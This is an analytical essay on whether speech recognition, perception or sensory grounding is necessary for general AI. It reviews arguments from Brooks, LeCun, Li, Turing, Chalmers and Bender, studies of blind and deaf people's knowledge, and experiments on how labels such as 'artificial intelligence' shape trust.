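- The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, while the lower layers kept it from hitting anything.

Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects using four one-bit sensors each and a program that fitted on a single chip of 256 logic gates. They are good evidence that a machine can act sensibly in a room without a symbolic description of it, but they are not evidence about systems that don't move through physical space. Brooks wrote that neither his approach nor the older symbolic one seemed close to human-level intelligence. Language models have since learned to converse, write programs and solve problems from the kind of typed input he dismissed.

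Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, described a pattern that people often cite in support of Brooks. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He also explained it by evolution, arguing that people have inherited highly refined machinery for seeing and moving, so these feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Speech recognition fits the pattern, since toddlers learn it without lessons and engineers worked on it for decades.

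However, the paradox concerns how difficult abilities are to build, and it doesn't show that one depends on another. If reasoning is easier to build than perception, one would expect machines to become good at reasoning before they become good at seeing or moving. If perception and action were prerequisites for reasoning, they would have to come first.

### LeCun's comparison of a child with a language model

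The best-known current version of the claim about ability comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. LeCun argues that text carries too little information for a machine to learn how the world works. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, a blog post, copies out his calculation. A large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at 2 bytes each. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received data through 2 million optic nerve fibres, which LeCun takes to carry 10 bytes a second each:

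16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1,150 trillion bytes

LeCun concluded that the child has seen 50 times more data than the largest language model. The version of the calculation that Le copied also mistakenly multiplies the text by 0.75 words per token, even though it already counts bytes per token. Without that factor, the text comes to 20 trillion bytes and the child has received 58 times as much, close to LeCun's figure.

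The result depends mostly on LeCun's figure of 10 bytes a second for each nerve fibre. At that rate, the two optic nerves together would carry 160 million bits a second, whereas other estimates range from about 1 million to 10 million. LeCun's comparison has also changed. In July 2026, The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reported him as saying that all the text on the internet comes to about 100 trillion bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision. The original calculation gives that amount if each fibre carries 1 byte a second instead of 10. The table compares the child's total with both amounts of text.

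| Rate assumed for both eyes together | Visual data by age four | Compared with 20 trillion bytes of text | Compared with 100 trillion bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million bits a second | 1,150 trillion bytes | 58 times | 12 times |
| 16 million bits a second | 115 trillion bytes | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 million bits a second | 72 trillion bytes | 3.6 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 million bits a second | 7.2 trillion bytes | 0.4 times | 0.07 times |

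The child's advantage could thus be large, small or nonexistent. A young child does receive a great deal of data that nobody has written down, but this is the only conclusion that holds in every row.

Counting bytes also ignores redundancy. Two successive glimpses of a quiet room are nearly identical, so the second adds little. LeCun considers this an advantage, because a self-supervised system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which is possible only if the parts are related. He is right that the system could learn nothing from pure noise, but the more predictable the data are, the less each extra byte adds. Writers, by contrast, have already selected what they think is worth recording. A page about tides may teach more about the moon than a year of looking at it, although no book teaches much about how a wet towel hangs. The calculation also does not explain how children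 blind from birth learn to reason.

Better evidence for LeCun's view comes from how little language children need. Frank (2023) estimates that a child receives a thousand to a hundred thousand times less language than a large language model. Rich sensory experience could make up the difference, but so could innate constraints that speed up learning. Even if sensory experience is the explanation, it may only make learning more efficient, and a machine could compensate with more text.

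LeCun has built a company on the argument. He left Meta in late 2025 after roughly 12 years as its chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs, which Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes as a $1.03 billion bet against language models. AMI works on world models, systems that learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next. LeCun's method, JEPA, learns an abstract description of a scene and predicts how that description will change. It does not predict every pixel of a video, because most of the detail is unpredictable and the result would be a blur.

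The results so far are inconclusive. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the method's training target but showed that current models remain brittle. In September, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarised a TechCrunch report that AMI and similar companies were disclosing little about their progress.

### Li's argument for spatial intelligence

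Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, makes a related argument about spatial intelligence, by which she means the ability to picture, manipulate and reason about objects in physical space. In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She cites James Hargreaves, who saw that one worker could spin several threads at once if the spindles stood side by side, and Watson and Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA with models of metal and wire. The Decoder quotes her as saying that none of this reasoning "can be captured in text alone".

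Li also writes, in a passage quoted in the University of Virginia's *Spatial Intelligence*, that the best multimodal models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and cannot find their way through mazes or predict basic physics. This was a serious weakness in late 2025. Since these models could already take in images, their failures show that image input alone does not produce spatial reasoning, but not that other thinking depends on it. The same models were already useful for abstract work, which suggests that at least some kinds of thought do not depend on spatial reasoning.

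Her company, World Labs, is trying to supply what is missing. According to *Fei-fei Li shares her view on spatial intelligence*, Li described its aim in June 2026 as a "large world model" and traced the idea to the evolution of animal intelligence, which began with seeing and moving. In July the company bought SceniX. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses how simulation could help to train robots and why robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training from language models. The prerequisite claim would gain real support if such systems were much better than language models at tasks that have nothing to do with space, but not if they only succeeded at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

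### From contact with the world to recognising speech

Even if all these arguments are sound, they show only that an intelligent machine needs some contact with the world, not that it needs hearing in particular. Harnad writes that it is unclear how many senses, or what kind of body, grounding requires. The robot Allen used sound to navigate, through sonar, but could not recognise speech. Li starts with seeing and moving, and LeCun starts with video.

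Hearing is a minor channel if the senses are measured by data volume, as LeCun measures them. Each auditory nerve has about 30,000 fibres, compared with a million in each optic nerve, so if every fibre carried the same amount, the ears would deliver about 3% as much data as the eyes. The words in speech carry far less data, about 15 bytes a second at 150 words a minute. A speaker's tone and accent add information, but a speech recogniser discards both when it produces a transcript. The transcript is only text, so if text contains too little information to teach a machine about the world, the output of speech recognition does too.

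Speech recognition itself would be a prerequisite only if something essential to thought could be learned from spoken words and in no other way. Language is the obvious candidate, but deaf children who grow up with a sign language learn it by sight, and language models learn language from writing. Hearing might be useful for social skills, since a voice can reveal when someone is joking or afraid, but faces and gestures convey much of the same information. The claim that a machine must learn as hearing children do would need a separate argument, since Keller did not learn that way.

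None of the arguments by Harnad, Brooks, LeCun or Li includes such a premise, and Harnad's remarks on Keller count against it. In his account of how a system learns the word "horse", the network needs to see horses and be given their name. The name could be spoken, signed or typed.

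## The view that general ability does not need the senses

Turing proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he did not think this mattered much. He said the education of the deafblind American writer Helen Keller showed that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

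But the means of communication must carry enough information. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can only reward or punish, each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one word out of a thousand takes about ten such answers, so teaching a 200-word poem this way would take about 2,000. Turing therefore wanted a second channel for giving the machine instructions in a symbolic language, for which a keyboard would be enough.

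Turing also guessed that people use most of the brain's storage for visual impressions and only a small fraction for higher thinking. He thought a billion binary digits would be enough for the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man", though language models that converse well need many times more. Turing assumed that a mind could do without vision and keep most of its thinking, which is the opposite of what Brooks assumed.

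Keller is a weaker example than Turing suggested. She could see and hear until she was about nineteen months old, when most children already understand many words. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) adds that she kept touch, taste, smell and the bodily senses. Her case shows that a person can get an education without working eyes or ears, but not that someone who had never seen or heard could do so, since a mind may need sight or hearing only at the start. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. Human cases can therefore show that particular senses are unnecessary, but not that a mind could develop with none.

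### Perception as a source of symbols

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave this view its best-known theoretical basis in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical symbol system has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything generally intelligent must be such a system. The system contains symbols and processes that build and change expressions made of them. A symbol is a physical pattern, such as a group of bits in a computer's memory, that can form part of a larger expression.

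Newell and Simon say that an expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. In a chess program, for example, some bits designate a rook if the program's choice of move depends on where the rook is. The system interprets an expression when the expression designates a process and the system carries it out.

If the hypothesis is right, perception matters because it supplies symbols. A speech recogniser and a keyboard can both supply the words "open the door", and the thinking that follows can be identical. Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim. They reasoned that if people think by manipulating symbols, programs that successfully model human behaviour are part of the evidence for the hypothesis.

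Their definition of designation still requires some connection between a symbol and what it is about. For a door, that connection has to run through the machine's inputs or outputs. For a number or a step in a proof, the object can be another expression in memory, so mathematics needs no senses. The hypothesis also gives little indication of how hard it is to turn a noisy signal into the right symbols, which is the problem in speech recognition.

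Language models are imperfect evidence for Newell and Simon's view. They receive and produce symbols, but in between they calculate with long lists of numbers that don't behave like the expressions in the lecture. Their success supports the narrower claim that typed input can be enough for a great deal of intelligent behaviour.

### Chalmers's pure thinker

Chalmers asks whether any possible thinker, including a machine, must at some time have had the capacity to sense. To be fair to those who say yes, he defines sensing broadly, so that receiving input from outside, having sensory experience and using picture-like representations each count. A pure thinker is a being that thinks but has never had any of these capacities.

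The idea dates back at least to the eleventh century, when the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air. The man could not see anything or feel his own limbs, but he would still affirm that he existed. Avicenna's man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with none. It starts with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

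Chalmers argues that this system is conceivable, and that what is conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. He then considers theories that might defeat it. One holds that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he reports that the evidence on abstract domains such as mathematics strongly favours concepts that are not tied to any one sense. Similarly, the evidence for theories that base thought on the body, on movement or on the environment suggests that some thinking depends on these things, but ruling out a pure thinker would require that all thinking does.

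A pure thinker would have a limited mental life. Chalmers also considers a being that can exchange text but has no other senses, which is closer to a language model. The table summarises what each could probably think about, in his view.

| Subject | Pure thinker | Thinker that also exchanges text |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | Yes | Yes |
| Causes and laws of nature | Yes, as abstract hypotheses | Yes, and it can learn from others which laws hold |
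| A particular person, or water | Only by description | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
| Space | As mathematics, not as people experience it | Much the same |
| Red, loud or painful | Incompletely | Incompletely, though it can use the words knowledgeably |

Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses is not, by itself, a reason to deny that language models think, but he does not claim that they do. Text input might even count as a sense under his broad definition, in which case a language model would not be a pure thinker.

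The argument is good against anyone who says that thought without senses is impossible in principle. It is much weaker against Brooks or LeCun, who are concerned with how a machine could become intelligent, because Avicenna's man and Chalmers's AI system start with their abilities already in place. A roboticist could accept that both are possible and still maintain that nobody will train a generally intelligent machine without a camera, and answering that claim requires evidence about learning.

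### What blind people know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He supposed that someone blind from birth might learn to call marigolds yellow and believe that the word described their texture. The cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have tested what people born blind know about colour.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and used another 35 sighted people online as a reference. The participants ordered animals by size and height, picked the odd one out by shape, and sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers then measured how closely the two groups' piles matched. They also measured how easily sighted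 people could put each feature into words, on a scale that rises towards 1 as people use fewer words and agree on them more.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, the easiest feature to describe, which suggests that they don't learn about appearance by memorising descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. This works for shape and texture, since birds have wings and feathers, but not for colour, since swans, sheep and polar bears are all white.

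The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When participants had to pick the odd one out by shape among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. More blind than sighted participants said sharks have scales, which is correct, though the scales are too fine to see easily.

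Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) disputed part of this in a published reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*. They argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn typical animal colours. A colour can be easy to name and still seldom come up in conversation. If that is true of animal colours, the poor result on colour may reflect a gap in what blind people hear more than how they learn. Kim and colleagues had considered whether people talk less about animal colours, but knew of no evidence that they do.

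A later study by Bedny's group distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding it. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the 20 blind participants said bananas were yellow, while practically all of the 19 sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought two books were less likely to be. They also made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island, whose colours nobody could have memorised. Bedny said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

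Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. On average, individual blind participants' answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. The model's answers correlated at an average of 0.5 with those of individual participants, whether blind or sighted.

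On the differences within pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the blind group (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group (0.23). Blind people often explained their answers by what the maker wanted, such as bright colours to hold a child's attention. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons in a similar way or relies on its far greater memory for text.

These studies show that language can convey a great deal about a sense someone has never had, but that it leaves gaps. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* likewise found that blind and sighted people shared much knowledge but differed in fine detail, most of all about animals. All the blind participants had touch, though, which helped them learn words such as "round" and "rough". The results count against making sight a prerequisite for general intelligence, but they can't show that a mind could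 do without every sense. They also provide no evidence about whether hearing is necessary, because these participants learned language by ear.

### Deaf children and access to language

Deaf children can learn language without speech. Those whose parents sign to them from birth babble with their hands, produce their first signs at about the age when hearing children say their first words, and later master a full grammar.

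Most deaf children have hearing parents, however, and many of those parents don't sign. Some of these children have little access to any language until they start school, and the effects can last for life. The linguist Rachel Mayberry compared deaf adults who had all begun to sign in later childhood. Those who had learned to speak before they lost their hearing became better signers than those who had little language of any kind before signing. Both groups had started signing late, so their starting age can't explain the difference. Having an earlier language helped, even though it was spoken rather than signed.

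People may well need early language, though not speech, to develop their full intelligence. The role of language is uncertain because a child without an accessible language also misses most teaching and conversation, and researchers cannot easily separate the effects. Adults who grew up without an accessible language still reason about practical matters, so some reasoning does not require language.

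Hearing speech isn't enough for hearing children to learn a language either. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. They also cite a study in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after brief sessions with a live speaker but not from television or radio. Children seem to need someone who responds to them and attends to the same things they do, as Turing's remark about two-way communication suggests. Language models do not need this, since they gain most of their command of language by predicting text that nobody addressed to them. A child's requirements for learning are therefore an unreliable guide to a machine's.

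### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller, both computational linguists, made the strongest case that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as the relation between a form and the speaker's communicative intention, which is about something outside language. Understanding is recovering that intention from the form. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn the other side of this relation, however much text it gets.

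Their octopus, impersonating one of the two castaways, faces three increasingly difficult conversations. It manages small talk, because a reply only has to sound right. When the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can only reply with the sort of praise it has seen before. Then a bear attacks, and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails here because the task requires connecting words accurately with real things.

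They tried the last case on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store and wait. They also asked it five times to continue "Three plus five equals", and it never answered eight. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum. Likewise, they said a model trained only on the text of computer programs could not work out what a program does when it runs.

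These soon proved wrong as predictions about ability. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Current language models do such sums easily, work out what programs will print and give sensible advice about bears.

One defence is that these systems had more than form to learn from. Bender and Koller had already accepted that some text contains extra information. For example, programmers often publish tests that pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and a learner equipped to recognise these tests might learn what the program means. Developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. This defence fits today's chatbots, but it doesn't explain how GPT-3 could do sums. Also, if ordinary text contains enough of this extra information, an argument about pure form doesn't establish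 a limit on what a text-only model can learn.

The other defence is that the reader supplies the meaning. The castaway finds the octopus's praise meaningful only because she assumes that a person sent it. This account is convincing for small talk but less so for advice about a bear attack, since advice that reliably saves people's lives does so whatever they assume about its author. A defender can still insist that the octopus doesn't understand its own advice, but that claim is about meaning and no longer predicts a task at which the octopus will fail.

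Bender and Koller's argument was wrong about ability because they thought a system without meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies. They did not consider that it could learn general patterns from text and apply them to new cases. Blind people do something similar when they work out the texture of an animal they have never touched, although they start from words they can connect with their own experience.

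The octopus argument also gives speech recognition no special role, because Bender and Koller count spoken words as form. If the octopus tapped a telephone line, it would hear people talking but would still never have seen the objects they mention, such as coconuts.

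## The view that AI should be described without the word intelligence

Some critics deny that speech recognition can be a milestone towards general AI, because they don't think there is one thing called intelligence that machines are gradually acquiring. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the octopus argument, makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an Oxford Research Encyclopedia article with the same title as Shapiro's. She writes that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her examples of what people call AI include transcription software, chess programs, and systems that predict protein shapes or recommend films. If these share only a label, progress in transcription is not progress towards general AI.

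On this view, speech recognition is automatic transcription, and people should judge it by its uses and errors. A program that gets one word in twenty wrong may be fine for searching an archive of lectures but dangerous for dictating drug doses, and people can see this without a theory of intelligence. The critics have several arguments for this position, some much better than others.

### A funding label from 1955

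John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a funding proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender says it was a marketing term even then. The group wanted to study programming languages, computational complexity, artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves, and needed a name for all of this that would appeal to a funder. They also wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's science of communication and control in animals and machines. In an essay on the name, David Gunkel quotes McCarthy's later explanation that he had hoped to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

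The history of speech recognition fits Bender's account. The transcription work she cites, a machine for recognising spoken digits, dates from 1952, three years before the term "AI" existed. She also points out that when AI fell out of fashion and lost its funding, researchers working on particular tasks carried on, often without calling their work AI.

But the origin of a name does not determine what it refers to seventy years later. The Dartmouth proposal also contained the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Bender fairly objects that calling this a conjecture let the group avoid defending it or defining its terms. Even so, a shared conjecture can unite a field before its members share any technology, and whether their methods later converged depends on what engineers built after 1955.

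Bender argues on scientific grounds that "intelligence" is no clearer when people apply it to each other. She calls it an ill-defined concept that rests on race science and on the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. Definitions of AI that appeal to human likeness have the same problem. She asks whether a system is AI if it can do something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything people can. The digit recogniser of 1952 met the first standard, but no speech recogniser will ever meet the second, however accurate it becomes.

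The disputes over Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory partly support her, since its founders disagreed about whether general ability is real. However, people's scores on different mental tests do correlate, whatever the motives of those who first measured them. One can also reject a single score and keep the separate abilities, as Burnell and colleagues do when they report ten faculties without a total.

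Colin Ashruf writes in Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026) that people call babies and dogs intelligent, but not a calculator or a chess computer that beats grandmasters. He thinks the word implies that something is more than a tool. If so, no achievement could qualify a machine as intelligent, because it would always be a tool's achievement. This resembles the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

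### Responsibility and engineering

The political argument is about who answers for a system's mistakes. In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". In *Artifice and Intelligence*, its executive director, Emily Tucker (2022), wrote that "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". She cited FrameWorks Institute research that had found widespread misconceptions about AI. Tucker's center sorted most of them into two groups: people did not know what AI was, and they assumed it was smarter than they were. Some saw predictive algorithms as a kind of divination. People who believe that are unlikely to ask who built a system or whether it works.

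The centre adopted four rules for its own writing:

- Say as specifically as possible what the technology is and how it works. For example, companies use massive data sets to train algorithms to match images of faces.
- Say what outsiders cannot find out. If a vendor treats its method for labelling workers' emotions as a trade secret, tell the reader.
- Name the company. Instead of "states use AI to verify the identities" of benefit claimants, write that states have contracts with ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching algorithm.
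- Attribute actions to people. "Machine training" sounds like something a person does with a machine, while "machine learning" sounds like something the machine does alone.

The rule about companies is probably the most valuable, because a claimant then knows whom to complain to. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* likewise argues that responsibility looks vaguer when a writer says a system "decided" than when the writer says a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. But a journalist could follow most of this advice and still write "ID.me's AI", so the rules support adding information better than they support banning a word.

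Tucker wrote that there was no indication that computers were close to being reliably mistaken for people, but this premise is now out of date. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators who chatted by text for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time, when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. Tucker's argument about responsibility still holds, and may be stronger now, since people are more likely to blame a machine that talks like a person.

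The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan makes a more practical complaint in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. It begins with an ultrasound during his partner's pregnancy. White spots near the fetus's heart led a geneticist to put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan found that the statistics behind this estimate came from a British study done a decade earlier on a lower-resolution machine. The newer machine showed more spots, and he concluded that many were just noise. The error was applying data from one machine to images from another, and calling computers intelligent would not have helped anyone find it.

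An engineer who measures a speech recogniser on audiobooks and then installs it in a noisy restaurant makes much the same mistake. Jordan wanted a new branch of engineering for systems that combine data, computers and people, and thought that calling everything AI hid the need for it. He listed speech recognition among the successes of what he called human-imitative AI, and argued that success in such areas was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving these larger engineering problems. His position is milder than Bender's, since he accepted that imitating human intelligence was a real research goal, but objected to treating it as the goal of everything engineers do with data.

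### Wishful mnemonics and their replacements

The linguistic argument goes back to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of its purpose, and a wishful one, such as "UNDERSTAND", describes what the programmer hopes it does. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) approvingly quotes McDermott's view that such a researcher is begging the question "until proven innocent", and should rename the routine "G0034" to see whether he can still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. A blog post, *wishful mnemonics* (2023), notes that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later borrowed the phrase for an item in her list of fallacies about AI.

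Bender and Inie apply the idea to everyday writing. They object to verbs of thought such as "recognize" and "understand", verbs of communication such as "told" and "lied", and sentences that make a system the agent, such as "ChatGPT helps the students". They would say what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", which suggests a skill. By these standards, "speech recognition" is itself a wishful mnemonic. An engineer means that the program matches audio to words, while an outsider may think of recognising a friend's voice. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call this kind of double meaning strategic polysemy, in a paper whose abstract appeared in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026).

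McDermott's test is easy to run on a speech recogniser. A tester could call the program G0034, play it a thousand phone calls and compare its output with correct transcripts. If it gets six words in a hundred wrong, its error rate on those calls is 6%, whatever it is called. Showing that it understands the calls would require other tests, such as whether it does what the callers ask. McDermott allowed that a program might pass such tests. Bender and Inie are stricter, holding that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. As with Harnad's claim about meaning, no test result could then count against their view, so it does not predict what machines will fail to do.

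Bender also questions the word "capabilities". She argues that developers infer capabilities from finite test sets, and that this inference has no support without a theory of how a system produces its answers. She is right to be wary about speech, because "it can recognise speech" leaves out how much accuracy varies between audiobooks and dinner parties. But her demand for a theory is too strong. Repeated success on new and varied cases is evidence of what a system can do, even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before anyone explained how.

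Critics have proposed several replacements for "artificial intelligence". Gunkel reports that the science fiction writer Ted Chiang recommends "applied statistics" and that Stefano Quintarelli coined SALAMI, for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. The acronym makes questions about whether such a system has feelings sound absurd. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), which Bender co-wrote, uses "probabilistic automation" for systems built on statistical analysis of large datasets. Ashruf suggests "adaptive statistical pattern engine". Gunkel himself would bring back "cybernetics", because "applied statistics" and SALAMI do not fit programs that reason with hand-written rules. Tucker gives up on a general term and names the task instead.

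Take an invented sentence: "The hospital's AI listens to patients and understands what they say." It could become:

- **Applied statistics:** "The hospital uses applied statistics to turn recordings of patients into text."
- **Naming the task:** "The hospital uses a program from Acme to transcribe appointments, and about one word in twelve comes out wrong."

The statistical version no longer implies that anything understands the patient, and it hints that the text is a best guess. But it would describe very different kinds of software almost as accurately, and it gives a patient nothing to act on. The version that names the task is much more useful to a patient, who can ask Acme which words the software gets wrong. If the software also translated for patients, summarised the visit and suggested a diagnosis, though, "transcribe" would understate what the hospital had installed, and the list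 of tasks might grow with every update.

### Whether the label changes people's judgments

Many of these critics assume that human-like language makes people trust machines too much. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of the label itself, in two online experiments that changed only the name of the system. Most participants were British. In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated what it referred to. In the second, 622 people read about a decision concerning an employee, made by either a human manager or a system with one of six names. In one version, the manager or system rated the employee's performance from the content and tone of recorded phone calls, which is a speech task. In the other, the manager or system chose which machine parts the employee should check.

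| Name | Competence (1–5) | Human-like traits (1–5) | Trust: rating phone calls (1–7) | Trust: assigning checks (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 1.76 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 1.90 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
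| Human manager | not asked | not asked | 4.61 | 5.38 |

The label clearly affects how people see a machine. People credited "artificial intelligence" with more human-like traits than most of the other terms, although even its average was below the midpoint of the scale. Bender and Inie cite research showing that people associate AI with higher competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models", and Langer and colleagues did find this. But "computer program" scored about as high as AI, and "computer" scored slightly higher, at 4.23, so a machine evidently doesn't need the word "intelligence" to sound capable.

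For the phone calls, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least and "sophisticated statistical model" most, the opposite of what critics of the label fear. The gap was 1.19 points on a seven-point scale. A company that wanted its staff to accept automated monitoring of their calls could therefore benefit from using terms like Chiang's. For assigning checks, the order nearly reversed, and "sophisticated statistical model" came last. Each average comes from only 40 to 48 people, so the exact ranking could easily change if the study were repeated.

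Langer and colleagues also asked the first group whether the system would be better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to evaluating job interviews. None of the other names produced ratings significantly different from those for "artificial intelligence", and all were within 0.14 points of those ratings on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that explicitly comparing the systems with people may have led participants to think of every system as "not a human". This result is the most relevant to the milestone question, and it provides no evidence that the label alone makes people think machines are nearer to human ability.

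Shoppers also seem wary of the label. Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes a survey of more than 1,000 American adults about eight categories of products and services. People said they were less likely to buy a television, for instance, when an otherwise identical description mentioned AI. The effect was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices. The university's announcement does not give the size of the effect.

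Other names also affect how people respond to AI. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) found across two studies that people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot". In the larger study, with 568 participants, people were also more likely to follow advice from the "algorithm", whether about stock prices or romantic attraction. Neither name contains the word "intelligence", so removing that word would not make descriptions neutral.

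Some evidence suggests that people expect too much of AI. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Participants believed that an AI was adjusting the pace in half of the trials, though there was no AI. They expected to do better with it even when told that it was unreliable and made performance worse. An online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not change expectations. However, the comparison was between an AI and no AI, so calling the system "adaptive software" might have raised expectations just as much.

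Two larger studies tested human-like wording in general. Inie and colleagues showed 954 people pairs of fictitious products, one described in human-like terms and one not. Participants were asked which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both. On each question, they chose the human-like description 51% of the time, not significantly different from half. They did favour it for some products, such as recommendation systems. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 Americans read several pages about AI. Comparing human-like with neutral wording, they found evidence favouring no effect on 12 of 13 opinions and inconclusive evidence on the other. Reading about the dangers of AI did change some opinions. Hou and colleagues caution that a single session cannot detect small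 effects that might build up over years of exposure.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that the word "intelligence" makes people trust machines too much. Critics can still object that the word is inaccurate, but that objection depends on whether they are right about the technology.

### Models that do many tasks in one network

Bender writes that the technologies called AI are "all separate systems", each built for its own purpose, even if some share similar components. She argues that if one machine seemed to do everything, people would have the illusion that it could learn flexibly. Her claim that the systems are separate holds for many of her examples, since a program that predicts protein shapes, for instance, cannot transcribe a phone call.

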